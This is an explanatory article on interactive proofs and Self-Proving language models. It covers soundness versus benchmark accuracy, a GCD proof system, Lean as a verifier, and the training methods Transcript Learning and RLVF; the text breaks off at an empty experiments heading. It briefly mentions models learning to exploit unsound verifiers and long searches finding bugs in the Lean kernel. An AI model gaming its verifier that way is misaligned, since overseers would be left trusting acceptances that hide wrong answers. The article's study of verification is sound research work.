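# Interactive proofs for language models: how a prover convinces a verifier, and what acceptance guarantees

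## Interactive proofs and the two kinds of guarantee

In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to try to convince it that a claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier has limited computing power and does not trust the prover, so it asks questions, checks the replies, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The idea dates from the 1980s and belongs to cryptography and to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Language models have given it a new use because they put their users in roughly the verifier's position. Users often could not have worked out a model's answers themselves, and some of those answers are wrong.

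### Completeness and soundness

A proof in a mathematics book is a fixed text that may take years to find but that any reader can check line by line. NP is the class of problems whose true claims all have a short written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the claim). For example, to prove that some route through a road network passes every town exactly once, the prover writes down the route and the verifier checks it. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) shows the limits of written proofs by contrasting this claim with its opposite, that no such route exists. No short proof of the opposite claim is known, and ruling out the candidate routes one by one could take exponential time.

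Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, proposed a more general kind of proof for the same limited verifier. Their verifier still runs in polynomial time, but it may toss coins, exchange messages with the prover, and make a mistake with small probability. Babai independently proposed a similar model, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which Merlin (the prover) sees every coin that Arthur (the verifier) tosses, whereas the verifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' model can keep its coins secret. Goldwasser and Sipser later showed that the same claims can be proved in both models.

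A protocol runs for some number of rounds. In each round the verifier sends a question and the prover sends a reply, and the full record of the interaction is the transcript. (Goldreich (2007), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, counts every message as a round, so round counts differ between authors.) A verifier has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** There is an honest prover, one that follows the protocol, which gets every true claim accepted.
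- **Soundness.** No prover at all gets a false claim accepted with probability above s. The number s is the soundness error.

Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A verifier that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything has a soundness error of zero. Completeness requires only that one good prover exists, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power that knows the verifier's program. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coins.

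The verifier also has to be more efficient than the honest prover. Otherwise, as *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) explains, the verifier could run the honest prover's program and compute the answer itself, which would make the definition trivial. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) makes the same point and adds that the prover's advantage can be either speed or extra information about the input, such as the solution to a puzzle that the prover constructed.

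Randomness matters because, if the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out every question in advance and send all its replies at once. The verifier could then check that text without any conversation, so the claim would have an ordinary written proof. Goldreich states the stronger result that even a verifier with coins gains nothing over written proofs if its soundness error has to be exactly zero. If no sequence of coin tosses and replies ever leads the verifier to accept a false claim, then a single accepting transcript, together with the coins, proves the claim. Verifying claims outside NP therefore requires tolerating some chance of accepting a false claim.

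### Proving that two graphs differ

The standard example is an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if some renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover writes down the renaming. Proving that they are not isomorphic looks much harder, since a graph with n vertices has n! renamings, more than two quintillion for 20 vertices. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair, but Goldreich and colleagues found an interactive one. Both parties have the graphs G₀ and G₁, and the prover claims that they are not isomorphic.

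1. The verifier tosses a fair coin in secret and picks G₀ or G₁ accordingly.
2. It renames the vertices of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover works out whether H is a copy of G₀ or of G₁ and replies with 0 or 1.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin. Otherwise it rejects.

Take a case where the claim is true. G₀ is a star, with one vertex in the middle and edges to three others, and G₁ is a path of four vertices in a row. Both have four vertices and three edges. However the verifier scrambles the names, a copy of the star has a vertex with three edges and a copy of the path has none, so an honest prover always names the right graph. (For graphs this small the verifier could manage alone. For large ones, nobody knows a polynomial-time method that could play the prover's part on every pair.)

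Now suppose the claim is false, and G₁ is the same path as G₀ with its vertices in a different order. A random renaming of G₀ then has the same distribution as a random renaming of G₁, so H contains no information about the coin. Any reply the prover gives matches the coin with probability 1/2, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. This probability is the soundness error of one round. In this protocol, the coin must stay secret, because a prover that could read it would pass every time.

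An error probability of 1/2 is too high for practical use, but repeating the protocol shrinks it quickly. The verifier uses a fresh coin flip and a fresh renaming in each round, and accepts only if every reply matches. Because the rounds are independent, it accepts a false claim after k rounds with probability (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1/1024 for ten rounds and less than one in a million for twenty. An honest prover with a true claim never gives a wrong reply, so the extra rounds do not hurt completeness. Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same method with numbers in place of graphs. The verifier sends n disguised numbers of two possible kinds, and a prover with a false claim sorts all of them correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

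The figure of 1/1024 is a probability over the verifier's coins, so it holds for any pair of graphs, even one that an adversary picked in order to cheat. It is the probability that a false claim passes, which differs from the probability that a claim which passed is false. Somebody who submits 1,024 false claims can expect one of them to pass. Letting a prover try again after every rejection also raises the overall chance of error, since each attempt is another chance for a false claim to pass. Running thirty rounds brings the error probability of a single attempt below one in a billion.

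### What IP = PSPACE does and does not provide

The class of problems that have interactive proofs is called IP. Around 1990 Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and also the opposites of NP claims, such as the claim that no route passes through every town. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP.

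One half of the theorem is fairly direct. For any fixed verifier, a best possible prover can go through all the ways in which the conversation could continue and choose the reply with the highest chance of acceptance, and Goldreich shows that polynomial memory is enough for this. The other half turns logic into arithmetic. The claim "no assignment of true and false to these n variables satisfies this formula" becomes "this polynomial, summed over all 2ⁿ assignments of 0 and 1, gives 0". The verifier cannot add up 2ⁿ terms, so the protocol removes one variable per round:

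- The prover sends a polynomial p in one variable, which is supposed to describe how the rest of the sum depends on that variable.
- The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) equals the value that the prover claimed before. It then picks a random number r from a large finite set, and p(r) becomes the new claimed value for a sum with one variable fewer.

If the old value was false, a polynomial that passes the check must differ from the true one. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so for a random r the prover's next claim is almost always false too. After n rounds no sum remains, and the verifier computes the final value itself.

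The lecture notes *Self-Proving LLMs* by Gozon and Tian (2026), from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, summarize the theorem very informally: with help from a powerful but untrusted prover, an efficient verifier can check any computational problem one could dream of solving. This is a fair summary for problems with an exact formal statement. Questions such as what to say to one's professor have no such statement, and the notes list this kind of ambiguity as an open problem.

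A more basic gap for language models is that the theorem guarantees that an honest prover exists but gives no method for training a model to act as one. The general strategy of searching through all continuations may take exponential time. Training a model to give right answers also does not automatically train it to answer a verifier's questions about them. The honest prover in the theorem sends polynomial coefficients, and Gozon and Tian doubt that anyone can expect such messages from a model trained on natural language.

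### Accuracy on typical inputs

Machine learning usually comes with a different kind of promise. It starts from an input distribution μ, a probability distribution that describes which inputs turn up in practice. Write F(x) for the correct answer to an input x, M(x) for the model's answer, and x ∼ μ for a random draw from μ. In the definition that Amit and colleagues use, the model is α-correct if

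Pr[ M(x) = F(x) ] ≥ α, for x ∼ μ.

Nobody can compute this probability exactly for an interesting task, so people estimate it from a sample. A benchmark score is such an estimate.

The classical theory of learning from samples goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Its standard is now known as PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and has two parameters. A learning algorithm receives random examples from μ and outputs a rule. It meets the standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that rule has error at most ε on further inputs from the same μ. The algorithm has to achieve this for every target rule in some given class and for every distribution μ. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the ε allows for the mistakes that remain even when the sample was fine. (Valiant used a single number h and set both to 1/h, while noting that two separate parameters would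 be more precise.)

Valiant illustrates this with an urn that holds S types of marble in unknown proportions. The learner wants to know which types there are. Valiant proves that after 2h(S + ln h) random draws, with probability above 1 − 1/h, the types drawn account for all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. With ten types and h = 100, this takes a little over 2,900 draws. The draws may still miss a type that makes up half a percent of the urn without violating the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't help someone who cares about that particular type.

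Amit and colleagues give the example of Bob, a student preparing for an algebra exam who cannot solve one of the questions. He asks a language model, which answers 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he still has to decide whether to believe this particular answer. He could ask for an explanation, but a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer or explain a right one badly.

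If Bob's question were drawn at random from the benchmark's distribution, and he knew nothing else about it, 90% confidence would be reasonable. But he is asking because he got stuck, so the question is probably harder than average. Very different models could also get the same score. One might err on a tenth of its attempts at any question. Another might always answer nine tenths of the questions correctly and always fail on the rest, so if it got Bob's question wrong, asking again would produce the same mistake.

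The difference from soundness lies in the order of the quantifiers. The accuracy of a model is a statement about most inputs: draw an input at random, and the answer is probably right. The input x is inside the probability, so errors on some inputs can hide behind successes on others. This is a typical-input guarantee, also called average-case. For soundness, the input comes first: take any input, any wrong answer to it and any prover, and the verifier will probably reject. Writing ⟨V, P⟩(x, y) for the verdict of verifier V on the claim "y is the correct answer to x" after it has questioned prover P, the condition is

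∀P ∀x ∀y ≠ F(x): Pr[ ⟨V, P⟩(x, y) accepts ] ≤ s.

Here x is fixed, and the probability is taken only over the coins of the two parties. The guarantee is therefore per-instance, also called worst-case. V also does not depend on P, so the same verifier must work against every prover. This is a much stronger requirement than each prover having some verifier that can catch it.

Neither guarantee implies the other. A model with 99.9% accuracy can still be wrong on the one input that matters to its user. A sound verifier, in turn, doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. If a model answered 42 to everything, a sound verifier would reject it nearly every time, and the user would know to discard the rejected answers.

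Schemes for language models often combine the two kinds of guarantee. With Self-Proving models, for instance, the verifier is sound on every input, but the model's success in convincing it is measured on average over inputs drawn from μ. In other schemes, the prover tries to prove a claim that is itself about an average, namely that a whole model is accurate on μ.

Goldreich describes protocols, known as arguments, whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Arguments can need less communication than interactive proofs, but repetition is less dependable for them, since running copies in parallel does not always reduce the error.

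With so many variants, the word "verified" means little until four questions have answers. For the graph protocol and for Bob's benchmark score the answers are these:

| Question | Graph non-isomorphism, ten rounds | A 90% benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | These two graphs are not isomorphic | The model answers about 90% of inputs from μ correctly |
| Who is the verifier? | A short program with secret coins | A grader with an answer key, who asks no follow-up questions |
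| Which provers does soundness cover? | All of them, with error at most 1/1024 | None: the score describes one model |
| Over which inputs does each guarantee hold? | Completeness and soundness: every pair of graphs | Accuracy: an average over μ, with no promise for any single input |

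## Models that prove each answer to a fixed verifier

If the model could prove its answer of 42 to a sound verifier, Bob would not have to guess whether to believe it. Amit and colleagues call a model Self-Proving if it can do this on most of its inputs. The model answers the question, then acts as the prover for that answer. The verifier is hand-written code, and a person has to prove its soundness on paper. The work first appeared as a preprint in 2024 and then at the NeurIPS machine learning conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025). Its main idea is to combine a guarantee for every input with one for typical inputs.

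### The definition

An interaction on an input x goes as follows:

1. The model reads x and outputs an answer y.
2. The verifier V reads x and y and sends a question q₁. The model replies with a₁. This continues for R rounds, and each reply may depend on everything that came before, as in a session with a chatbot.
3. V accepts or rejects.

The verifier V receives only the model's messages, not its parameters, so the same V can interact with any model. Classical interactive proof theory assumes that a suitable prover exists. In *Self-Proving Models*, a set of slides from the MIT course, Paradise (2026) asks where that prover should come from when the answers come from a trained model. He proposes training one network both to give answers and to prove them correct.

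V has to satisfy completeness and soundness for one particular function F, which assigns the correct answer to each input. Completeness here is perfect: for every x, the honest prover convinces V of F(x) with probability 1. The model has to meet a different condition. Write P_θ for the model with parameters θ. Its verifiability is

ver(θ) = Pr[ ⟨V, P_θ⟩(x, y) accepts ], for x ∼ μ and y ∼ P_θ(x).

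The probability is over the choice of input, the model's own randomness and V's coins. A model is β-Self-Proving with respect to V and μ if its verifiability is at least β. The guarantees then divide up like this:

| Guarantee | Whose property is it? | Which inputs? | Which provers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The verifier's | Every input | One honest prover |
| Soundness | The verifier's | Every input and every wrong answer | All provers |
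| Verifiability β | The model's, for a given V and μ | An average over μ | This model only |

The model gets the weaker kind of guarantee because nobody can expect training to reproduce the honest prover perfectly. Amit and colleagues point out that completeness in classical proof systems doesn't cover an "almost honest" prover, so one wrong symbol in a reply may cause the verifier to reject.

Once V has a soundness proof, anyone can estimate a model's verifiability without an answer key, because the formula for verifiability does not include the function F. The estimate comes from drawing inputs from μ, running V on each and calculating the fraction accepted. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) draws give an estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. About 6,600 inputs are enough for an error of at most two percentage points with 99% confidence.

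### Comparison with PAC learning

Like Valiant's standard, verifiability allows the model to fail on some inputs, as long as failures are rare under μ. The quantity 1 − β corresponds to Valiant's ε. Like any PAC guarantee, verifiability does not cover inputs from a different distribution, so a model that proves 95% of its answers on school algebra might prove hardly any on research problems.

The two guarantees differ, though, on inputs where the model fails. A rule that meets the PAC standard gives wrong answers in the same form as right ones, so its user can't tell them apart, whereas the verifier rejects each of a Self-Proving model's wrong answers with probability at least 1 − s. This bound holds even if the input distribution changes. If the inputs become harder, β may fall sharply and the user may see mostly rejections, but a wrong answer still passes with probability at most s.

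PAC also differs in being a requirement on a learning algorithm, while β-Self-Proving is a property of one finished model with one verifier and one μ. The β-Self-Proving definition has no δ for an unlucky training sample because it applies regardless of how the model was produced. The sample matters again when the question is how to train such a model. Amit and colleagues contrast their work with earlier protocols in which a learner proves that its model is PAC. Those protocols establish accuracy on average, whereas a Self-Proving model proves each answer individually.

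### A proof system for the greatest common divisor

The main example in the paper is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two positive integers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. Paradise uses the numbers 92 and 78. The model answers 2 and sends the pair −11 and 13 as its proof. The verifier checks that

- −11 · 92 + 13 · 78 = −1012 + 1014 = 2, which is the claimed answer, and
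- 2 divides 92 and 2 divides 78.

All of these hold, so the verifier accepts. In general, for inputs x₀ and x₁ and a positive answer y, the proof is a pair of integers z₀ and z₁, called Bézout coefficients. The verifier accepts exactly when z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ = y and y divides both inputs.

Any answer y that passes must equal the true GCD, g. Since y divides both inputs, it is a common divisor and can't be larger than g. Since g divides x₀ and x₁, it also divides z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, whatever the coefficients are. That sum equals y, so g divides y and y is at least g. Therefore, y = g.

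Two false claims about the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78 show why the verifier needs both checks. A prover that claims 4 can satisfy the equation by doubling the correct coefficients, since −22 · 92 + 26 · 78 = 4, but it fails the division check because 4 does not divide 78. A prover that claims 1 passes both divisions, but it would need integer coefficients with z₀ · 92 + z₁ · 78 = 1, and the left side is always even. The verifier rejects every false claim regardless of the prover's computing power or luck, so the soundness error is exactly zero.

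The honest prover finds the coefficients with the extended Euclidean algorithm. It divides 92 by 78 and gets the remainder 14, then divides 78 by 14 and gets the remainder 8, and continues through the remainders 6 and 2 until the remainder is 0. It then substitutes backwards to write 2 as a sum of multiples of 92 and 78. The number of divisions can grow with the length of the inputs, while the verifier always needs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions.

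This is a modest use of the framework. The verifier uses no randomness and asks no questions, so the coefficients are an ordinary written proof, and any computer can find a GCD quickly without help. The example is useful because it distinguishes giving a correct answer from being able to prove it. The task also has an efficient honest prover, but Zhao and Kang (2026), in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, notes on a lecture by Paradise, explain why one might still train a model to imitate it. The honest prover has to handle every input, including the hardest ones, while a model only has to handle inputs from μ and may take less computation to run.

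### From convincing to correct

A model that often convinces a sound verifier must also often be right. The proof splits the acceptances into those of right answers and those of wrong ones:

β ≤ Pr[V accepts]
 = Pr[V accepts and y is right] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong]
 ≤ Pr[y is right] + s · Pr[y is wrong]
 ≤ Pr[y is right] + s.

The third line uses soundness, which applies because the model is one of the provers that V must withstand. Rearranging gives

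Pr[y is right] ≥ β − s.

With β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, the model is right on at least 95% of inputs from μ. Gozon and Tian write the same bound as 1 − δ − ε, where ε is the model's rate of failing to convince and δ is the soundness error (not the δ of PAC learning). Keeping the factor Pr[y is wrong] in the last step gives the slightly stronger bound (β − s)/(1 − s).

Correctness does not imply verifiability. A model that answered every GCD question correctly but never produced a valid pair of coefficients would have 100% correctness and 0% verifiability.

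### What an accepted answer leaves open

Suppose that s = 0.01 and V has just accepted an answer. The probability that the answer is right depends on how often the model gives wrong answers as well as on s, so it isn't necessarily 99%.

Suppose a weak model is right, and able to prove it, on only 0.5% of inputs and wrong on the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it gives 500 right answers, and V accepts them all. It also gives 99,500 wrong answers, and V may accept up to 1% of these, or 995. Two thirds of the 1,495 accepted answers would then be wrong, even though V meets its guarantee.

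Verifiability is what rules this case out. By the stronger bound above, at most a fraction (1 − β)/(1 − s) of the model's answers are wrong. At most a fraction s of those pass, so the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is at most

s(1 − β) / ((1 − s)β).

The weak model has a verifiability of about 1.5%, and the formula again gives two thirds. With the same verifier and β = 0.9, it gives about 0.1%. A user needs both β and the verifier's soundness error to interpret an acceptance. Because β is an average over μ, the resulting confidence is also an average over μ. For one particular input from an unknown source, the user can rely only on soundness, which guarantees that a wrong answer had at most a 1% chance of being accepted.

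Lowering the soundness error s helps users of any model. If V questions the weak model twice about the same answer, with fresh random coins each time, and accepts only if both runs succeed, s falls to 0.0001. About 10 of the 99,500 wrong answers then pass, along with the same 500 right ones, so about 2% of accepted answers are wrong. However, a trained model may fail one of the two runs even when its answer is right, which lowers its verifiability.

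Trying again after a rejection has the opposite effect. Amit and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who needs one answer in a high-risk setting. If V rejects, they advise her to generate a new answer or find a better model. Suppose the model is always wrong on her input and she keeps asking. With s = 0.01, each attempt may pass with probability 1%, and over 100 fresh attempts the probability that at least one passes can reach

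1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The total risk over m attempts is at most m · s, so Alice should decide in advance how many attempts she will make and choose s accordingly. With s = 0.0001, the risk over 100 attempts is at most 1%. For the GCD system, s is zero, so she can try as often as she likes.

### What a rejection leaves open

The paper's abstract states that V detects all incorrect outputs of any model, which is true up to the soundness error. But V can also reject correct outputs, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the honest prover defends the right answer. If a trained model gives the right answer but sends a faulty proof, V rejects it.

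Most rejected answers can be correct ones that the model failed to prove. In one of the GCD experiments, a small transformer gave the right answer on 98.8% of test inputs but proved it on only 60.3%. No wrong answer can pass this verifier, so the 39.7% of inputs with rejected answers consisted of 1.2% where the answer was wrong and 38.5% where it was right. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct. A rejection doesn't show whether the answer is right or wrong. Showing that an answer is false requires an accepted proof of something incompatible with it. For example, a proof that the GCD is 2 also refutes the answer 1, because each pair of numbers has only one GCD.

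### Approximate answers and questions with several right answers

So far each input had exactly one right answer, and everything else counted as equally wrong. Amit and colleagues extend the definition with a loss function ℓ(x, y), which assigns each answer a number between 0 (exactly right) and 1, and a threshold λ for what is close enough. The verifier's conditions become:

- **Completeness.** The honest prover convinces V of every answer with ℓ(x, y) = 0.
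- **Soundness.** For every answer with ℓ(x, y) > λ, V accepts with probability at most s, whoever the prover is.

Their example is counting the primes up to a given number x below one billion. The loss is the distance from the true count, divided by a billion. There are 5,761,455 primes up to 100 million. If a user tolerates an error of 1,000, then λ is one millionth. The honest prover must be able to convince V of the exact count, and V must reject an answer of 5.8 million with probability at least 1 − s. An answer of 5,761,000 is off by 455, so V may accept or reject it. The previous derivation carries over, so a β-Self-Proving model is within the tolerance on at least a fraction β − s of inputs from μ.

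The same device covers questions with more than one right answer, since several values of y can have zero loss. For example, the Bézout coefficients for 92 and 78 can be 28 and −33 or −11 and 13. An accepted proof of one answer therefore doesn't rule out another. Some inputs may have no right answer, such as a request for a route that does not exist. A sound verifier has to reject any answer the model gives to these inputs, so they lower the model's verifiability even if the model correctly determines that no answer exists. To credit the model for this, the designer has to count "there is no such route" as an answer and find a proof system for that claim too. This may be much harder, as the difference between written proofs and their opposites showed. The paper's theorems about training use the simpler definition with one right answer.

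### Proof assistants as one-message verifiers

Many mathematicians and programmers already use a verifier of this kind in proof assistants such as Lean. A proof assistant combines a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs with a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. In Lean, the kernel does the final check. Paradise presents such systems as an interaction with a single message, in which the model sends its answer and a proof, and the kernel accepts or rejects without sending any queries. For the earlier example, the formal statement would be "the GCD of 92 and 78 equals y", and the model would fill in 2 for y and attach a proof. Amit and colleagues note that models that write proofs in Lean, Coq or Metamath all fit their definition, each for its own proof system.

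The GCD verifier checks only one kind of claim. Amit and colleagues' training methods require a separate model for each new function F, and Paradise lists as an open problem whether one model can learn to convince every verifier in some family. Proof assistants have a practical advantage because a single verifier already covers a wide range of questions. Lean, for example, can check proofs of statements from most of mathematics and of statements about what programs do.

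Completeness is weaker. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this strength cannot prove some true statements. A short statement that it can prove may still need an enormous proof. The kernel's work depends on the length of the proof, whereas the definition of an interactive proof limits the verifier's time based on the length of the claim.

Models can still do well because typical theorems are easier than the worst ones. In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) define "statistical provability" as the probability that a system reaches a verified proof within a fixed number of steps, averaged over a distribution of theorems. This is close to verifiability with a limit on effort. They hypothesize that the theorems people work on come from a structured and repetitive part of mathematics, where learned methods can beat general search. They caution against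 expecting the same success on a distribution concentrated on worst cases.

The systems that Sonoda and colleagues describe use the proof assistant's error messages to try again, often many times. Retrying would run into Alice's problem with a coin-tossing verifier, but it is harmless with a correct kernel because a false statement has no proof to find. If the kernel has a bug, a long search may find it. The forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes Lean as becoming "load-bearing" for several AI safety proposals and as attractive for training because it can check proofs fully. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, argued that Lean still has no clear notion of correctness for adversarial situations, and gave an AI-written proof as an example.

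### The formalization gap

The main objection to using proof assistants as verifiers for language models is that users ask questions in ordinary language, while Lean checks formal statements, and the translation may be wrong. According to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a proof assistant cannot guarantee that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant.

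A correct proof can answer the wrong question. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. Someone who asks whether 3 − 5 equals 0 probably means integers and expects "no". If the translation into Lean uses natural numbers, the model can prove "yes", and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. Contradictory assumptions cause the same problem. If a theorem assumes that n is an even prime greater than 2, any conclusion about n is provable in Lean, because no such number exists.

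The β − s bound can include this risk. Let t be the probability, over inputs from μ, that the formal statement fails to match what the user meant. An accepted answer can be wrong for the user either because V accepted a wrong formal answer or because the translation was off, so

Pr[y is right for the user] ≥ β − s − t.

With a perfect kernel, β = 0.9 and t = 0.1, the guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. The soundness error s holds for every input and every prover, while t is an average, and nobody has proved a limit on it. If the model translates the question, soundness doesn't protect the user at that step, because the model could pick a statement that is easier to prove than the one the user needed. The worst-case guarantee applies to the user's question only if somebody trustworthy writes or checks the formal statement.

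*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) observes that Lean checks proofs automatically, but that judging whether a model has translated a text correctly remains difficult. One reason is that the formal language is hard for both people and language models to learn. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* lists formalization projects from several fields that took human experts substantial time and effort. A user who turned to a model because a question was too hard may not be able to tell whether the formal version of it is faithful.

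Paradise addressed this objection in his MIT lecture by treating translation into formal statements as a separate challenge that complements Self-Proving models, according to Gozon and Tian. The definition supports him, since it takes a function F and a verifier for F as given. Some questions are already in exact form, such as computing a GCD or proving a theorem stated in Lean, and need no translation. Most questions people ask language models do need it, so even when the model proves a statement, someone still has to compare that statement with the original question.

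The framework also depends on verifiers with a proven s, but Paradise acknowledges in his slides that the verifiers people have used to train large models so far "have rarely been provably sound". Without a proven s, a high acceptance rate does not imply a high rate of correct answers, because the model may have learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. One of the next steps he lists is to develop practical Self-Proving models for sound verifiers, using special-purpose languages built on Lean.

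## Training a model to convince the verifier

A model can get nearly all GCDs right and still send faulty proofs, so training a Self-Proving model has to cover the proofs as well as the answers. Amit and colleagues propose two methods. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates interactions that the verifier accepted. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model generates its own attempts to convince the verifier, and training reinforces the ones that succeed.

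Neural networks learn from gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would change the quantity of interest. Neither method can compute a gradient through the verifier V, because V is an arbitrary program that outputs "accept" or "reject". The learner can, however, run V as often as it likes, because V is efficient and its code is known. V returns only a single bit at the end of an interaction, which doesn't show which message went wrong.

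### Transcript Learning

A language model writes one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Transcript Learning repeats three steps:

1. Draw an input x from μ and take a transcript in which V accepted the right answer to x.
2. For each token that the prover wrote in this transcript, compute pᵢ, the probability that the model gives to that token after reading x and the transcript up to that point. The verifier's questions serve only as context.
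3. Update the model's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ) · (∇log p₁ + ∇log p₂ + … + ∇log pₙ).

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇log pᵢ is the direction to move θ to make the i-th token more likely. The product is the probability that the model would write the prover's entire side of the transcript by itself if V asked the same questions. Its average over inputs and transcripts is the agreement, A(θ).

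The first gradient lemma states that the expected update is η · ∇A(θ), so on average each step raises the agreement. The proof uses the identity ∇P = P · ∇log P, which holds for any probability P that depends on θ. Here P is a product of token probabilities, so log P is the sum of their logarithms, which gives the update above.

The agreement A(θ) is a lower bound on the verifiability ver(θ), because V accepts whenever the model reproduces an accepted transcript word for word. Raising A(θ) therefore raises this bound, but ver(θ) can be much higher. For the input 92 and 78, for example, V accepts the coefficients 28 and −33 as well as −11 and 13. A model that always sends 28 and −33 for this input would convince V every time, but its agreement with transcripts that contain −11 and 13 would be zero. Variety in the transcripts also limits agreement, since if half of them contain one pair and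 half the other, no model can agree with more than half on average. The method is therefore best suited to transcripts that always use the same proof for the same input.

The product also causes trouble with long transcripts. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a transcript of 10 tokens has a weight of about 0.35, while one of 100 tokens has a weight of

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003.

The model is nearly right at every token, but the long transcript hardly changes its parameters. Ordinary language-model training avoids this by maximizing the sum of the log pᵢ, whose gradient is the same update without the product, so long transcripts keep their full influence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of that sum is also a lower bound on log A(θ).

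### Where accepted transcripts come from

If the honest prover is an efficient program, the learner can run it against V and record the interaction. For the GCD, this program is the extended Euclidean algorithm. Amit and colleagues point to doubly efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. Complexity theorists have built these for broad classes of problems, including all those solvable in polynomial time with memory smaller than the input.

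For harder problems, the learner can sometimes work backwards by choosing a proof first and constructing an input to fit it. Suppose a model should output primes p together with the prime factors of p − 1, which help to certify that p is prime. Finding these factors for a given large p is hard. It is much easier to choose the factors, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 · 3 · 7 + 1 = 43, which is prime. A few attempts are usually enough even for large numbers.

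Working backwards requires the constructed inputs to have the same distribution as the inputs users will supply. Amit and colleagues warn that a model might otherwise learn patterns in how the inputs were constructed instead of a general skill. They recommend using diverse generators and testing on inputs from other sources.

### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

RLVF needs no transcripts from outside:

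1. Draw x from μ and let the model answer it.
2. Run V on the answer, with the model replying to V's questions.
3. If V accepts, update θ ← θ + η · (∇log p₁ + … + ∇log pₙ), where the pᵢ now belong to the tokens that the model itself wrote. If V rejects, leave θ unchanged.

By the second gradient lemma, the expected update is η · ∇ver(θ), so RLVF follows the gradient of verifiability. This holds because ver(θ) is the sum of the probabilities of all accepting transcripts, and the gradient of each probability P is again P · ∇log P. The model samples its own transcripts, so a transcript with probability P appears a fraction P of the time. Sampling therefore supplies the factor P, and the update doesn't need the product used in Transcript Learning. RLVF also rewards every proof that V accepts, including 28 and −33, and it needs no answer key.

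The drawback is that every update is zero until V accepts a transcript, so the model learns nothing before then. If the model's verifiability is one in a million, only about one in 490 batches of 2,048 attempts contains an accepted transcript. An untrained model's verifiability is much lower. In the encoding that Amit and colleagues use for the GCD, a short answer with its proof takes nine tokens from a vocabulary of about 210, so random guessing would produce a given transcript of this length about once in 8 · 10²⁰ attempts. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest using Transcript Learning until V accepts a fair share of the model's transcripts, and then RLVF to raise that share.

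### The convergence theorem

For Transcript Learning, Amit and colleagues also prove how many transcripts are enough under certain conditions. The theorem uses three constants:

- C is the largest number of tokens that the prover sends in one interaction.
- B bounds the norm (the length) of the parameter vector.
- L is a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the log-probability of any token changes as the parameters change.

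Assume that A(θ) is concave and that some parameter vector of norm below B reaches an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2. If Transcript Learning then runs on

N ≥ 4C²B²L²/ε²

transcripts, the expected verifiability of the resulting model is at least 1 − ε. The expectation is over the random choice of transcripts.

The proof treats Transcript Learning as stochastic gradient ascent on A(θ), which uses noisy estimates of the gradient to increase A(θ). No step is longer than η · C · L. A classical result for concave functions then bounds the shortfall from the best agreement by BCL/√N, which is at most ε/2 for the stated N. The number of transcripts needed quadruples if the prover's messages double in length or if ε is halved. Proof systems with short messages should therefore be easier to learn.

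A concave function has no flat stretches or smaller peaks below its maximum, so following the gradient leads to the maximum. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's agreement is not concave in its parameters, but they defend the assumption of concavity as a common simplification in learning theory.

Even where A(θ) is concave, the required N can be enormous. A concave function never rises above its tangent lines, so if the agreement starts near 0 and reaches almost 1 within a distance of B, its slope at the start must be at least about 1/B. But that slope is at most C · L times the product of the token probabilities. For an untrained model that gives 210 tokens equal probability, and transcripts of nine tokens, this product is about 10⁻²¹, so CBL has to be roughly 10²¹ and N exceeds 10⁴². The theorem identifies what makes learning harder, but it doesn't account for the success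 of the GCD experiments with about ten million transcripts. RLVF has no convergence theorem yet.

### The GCD experiments

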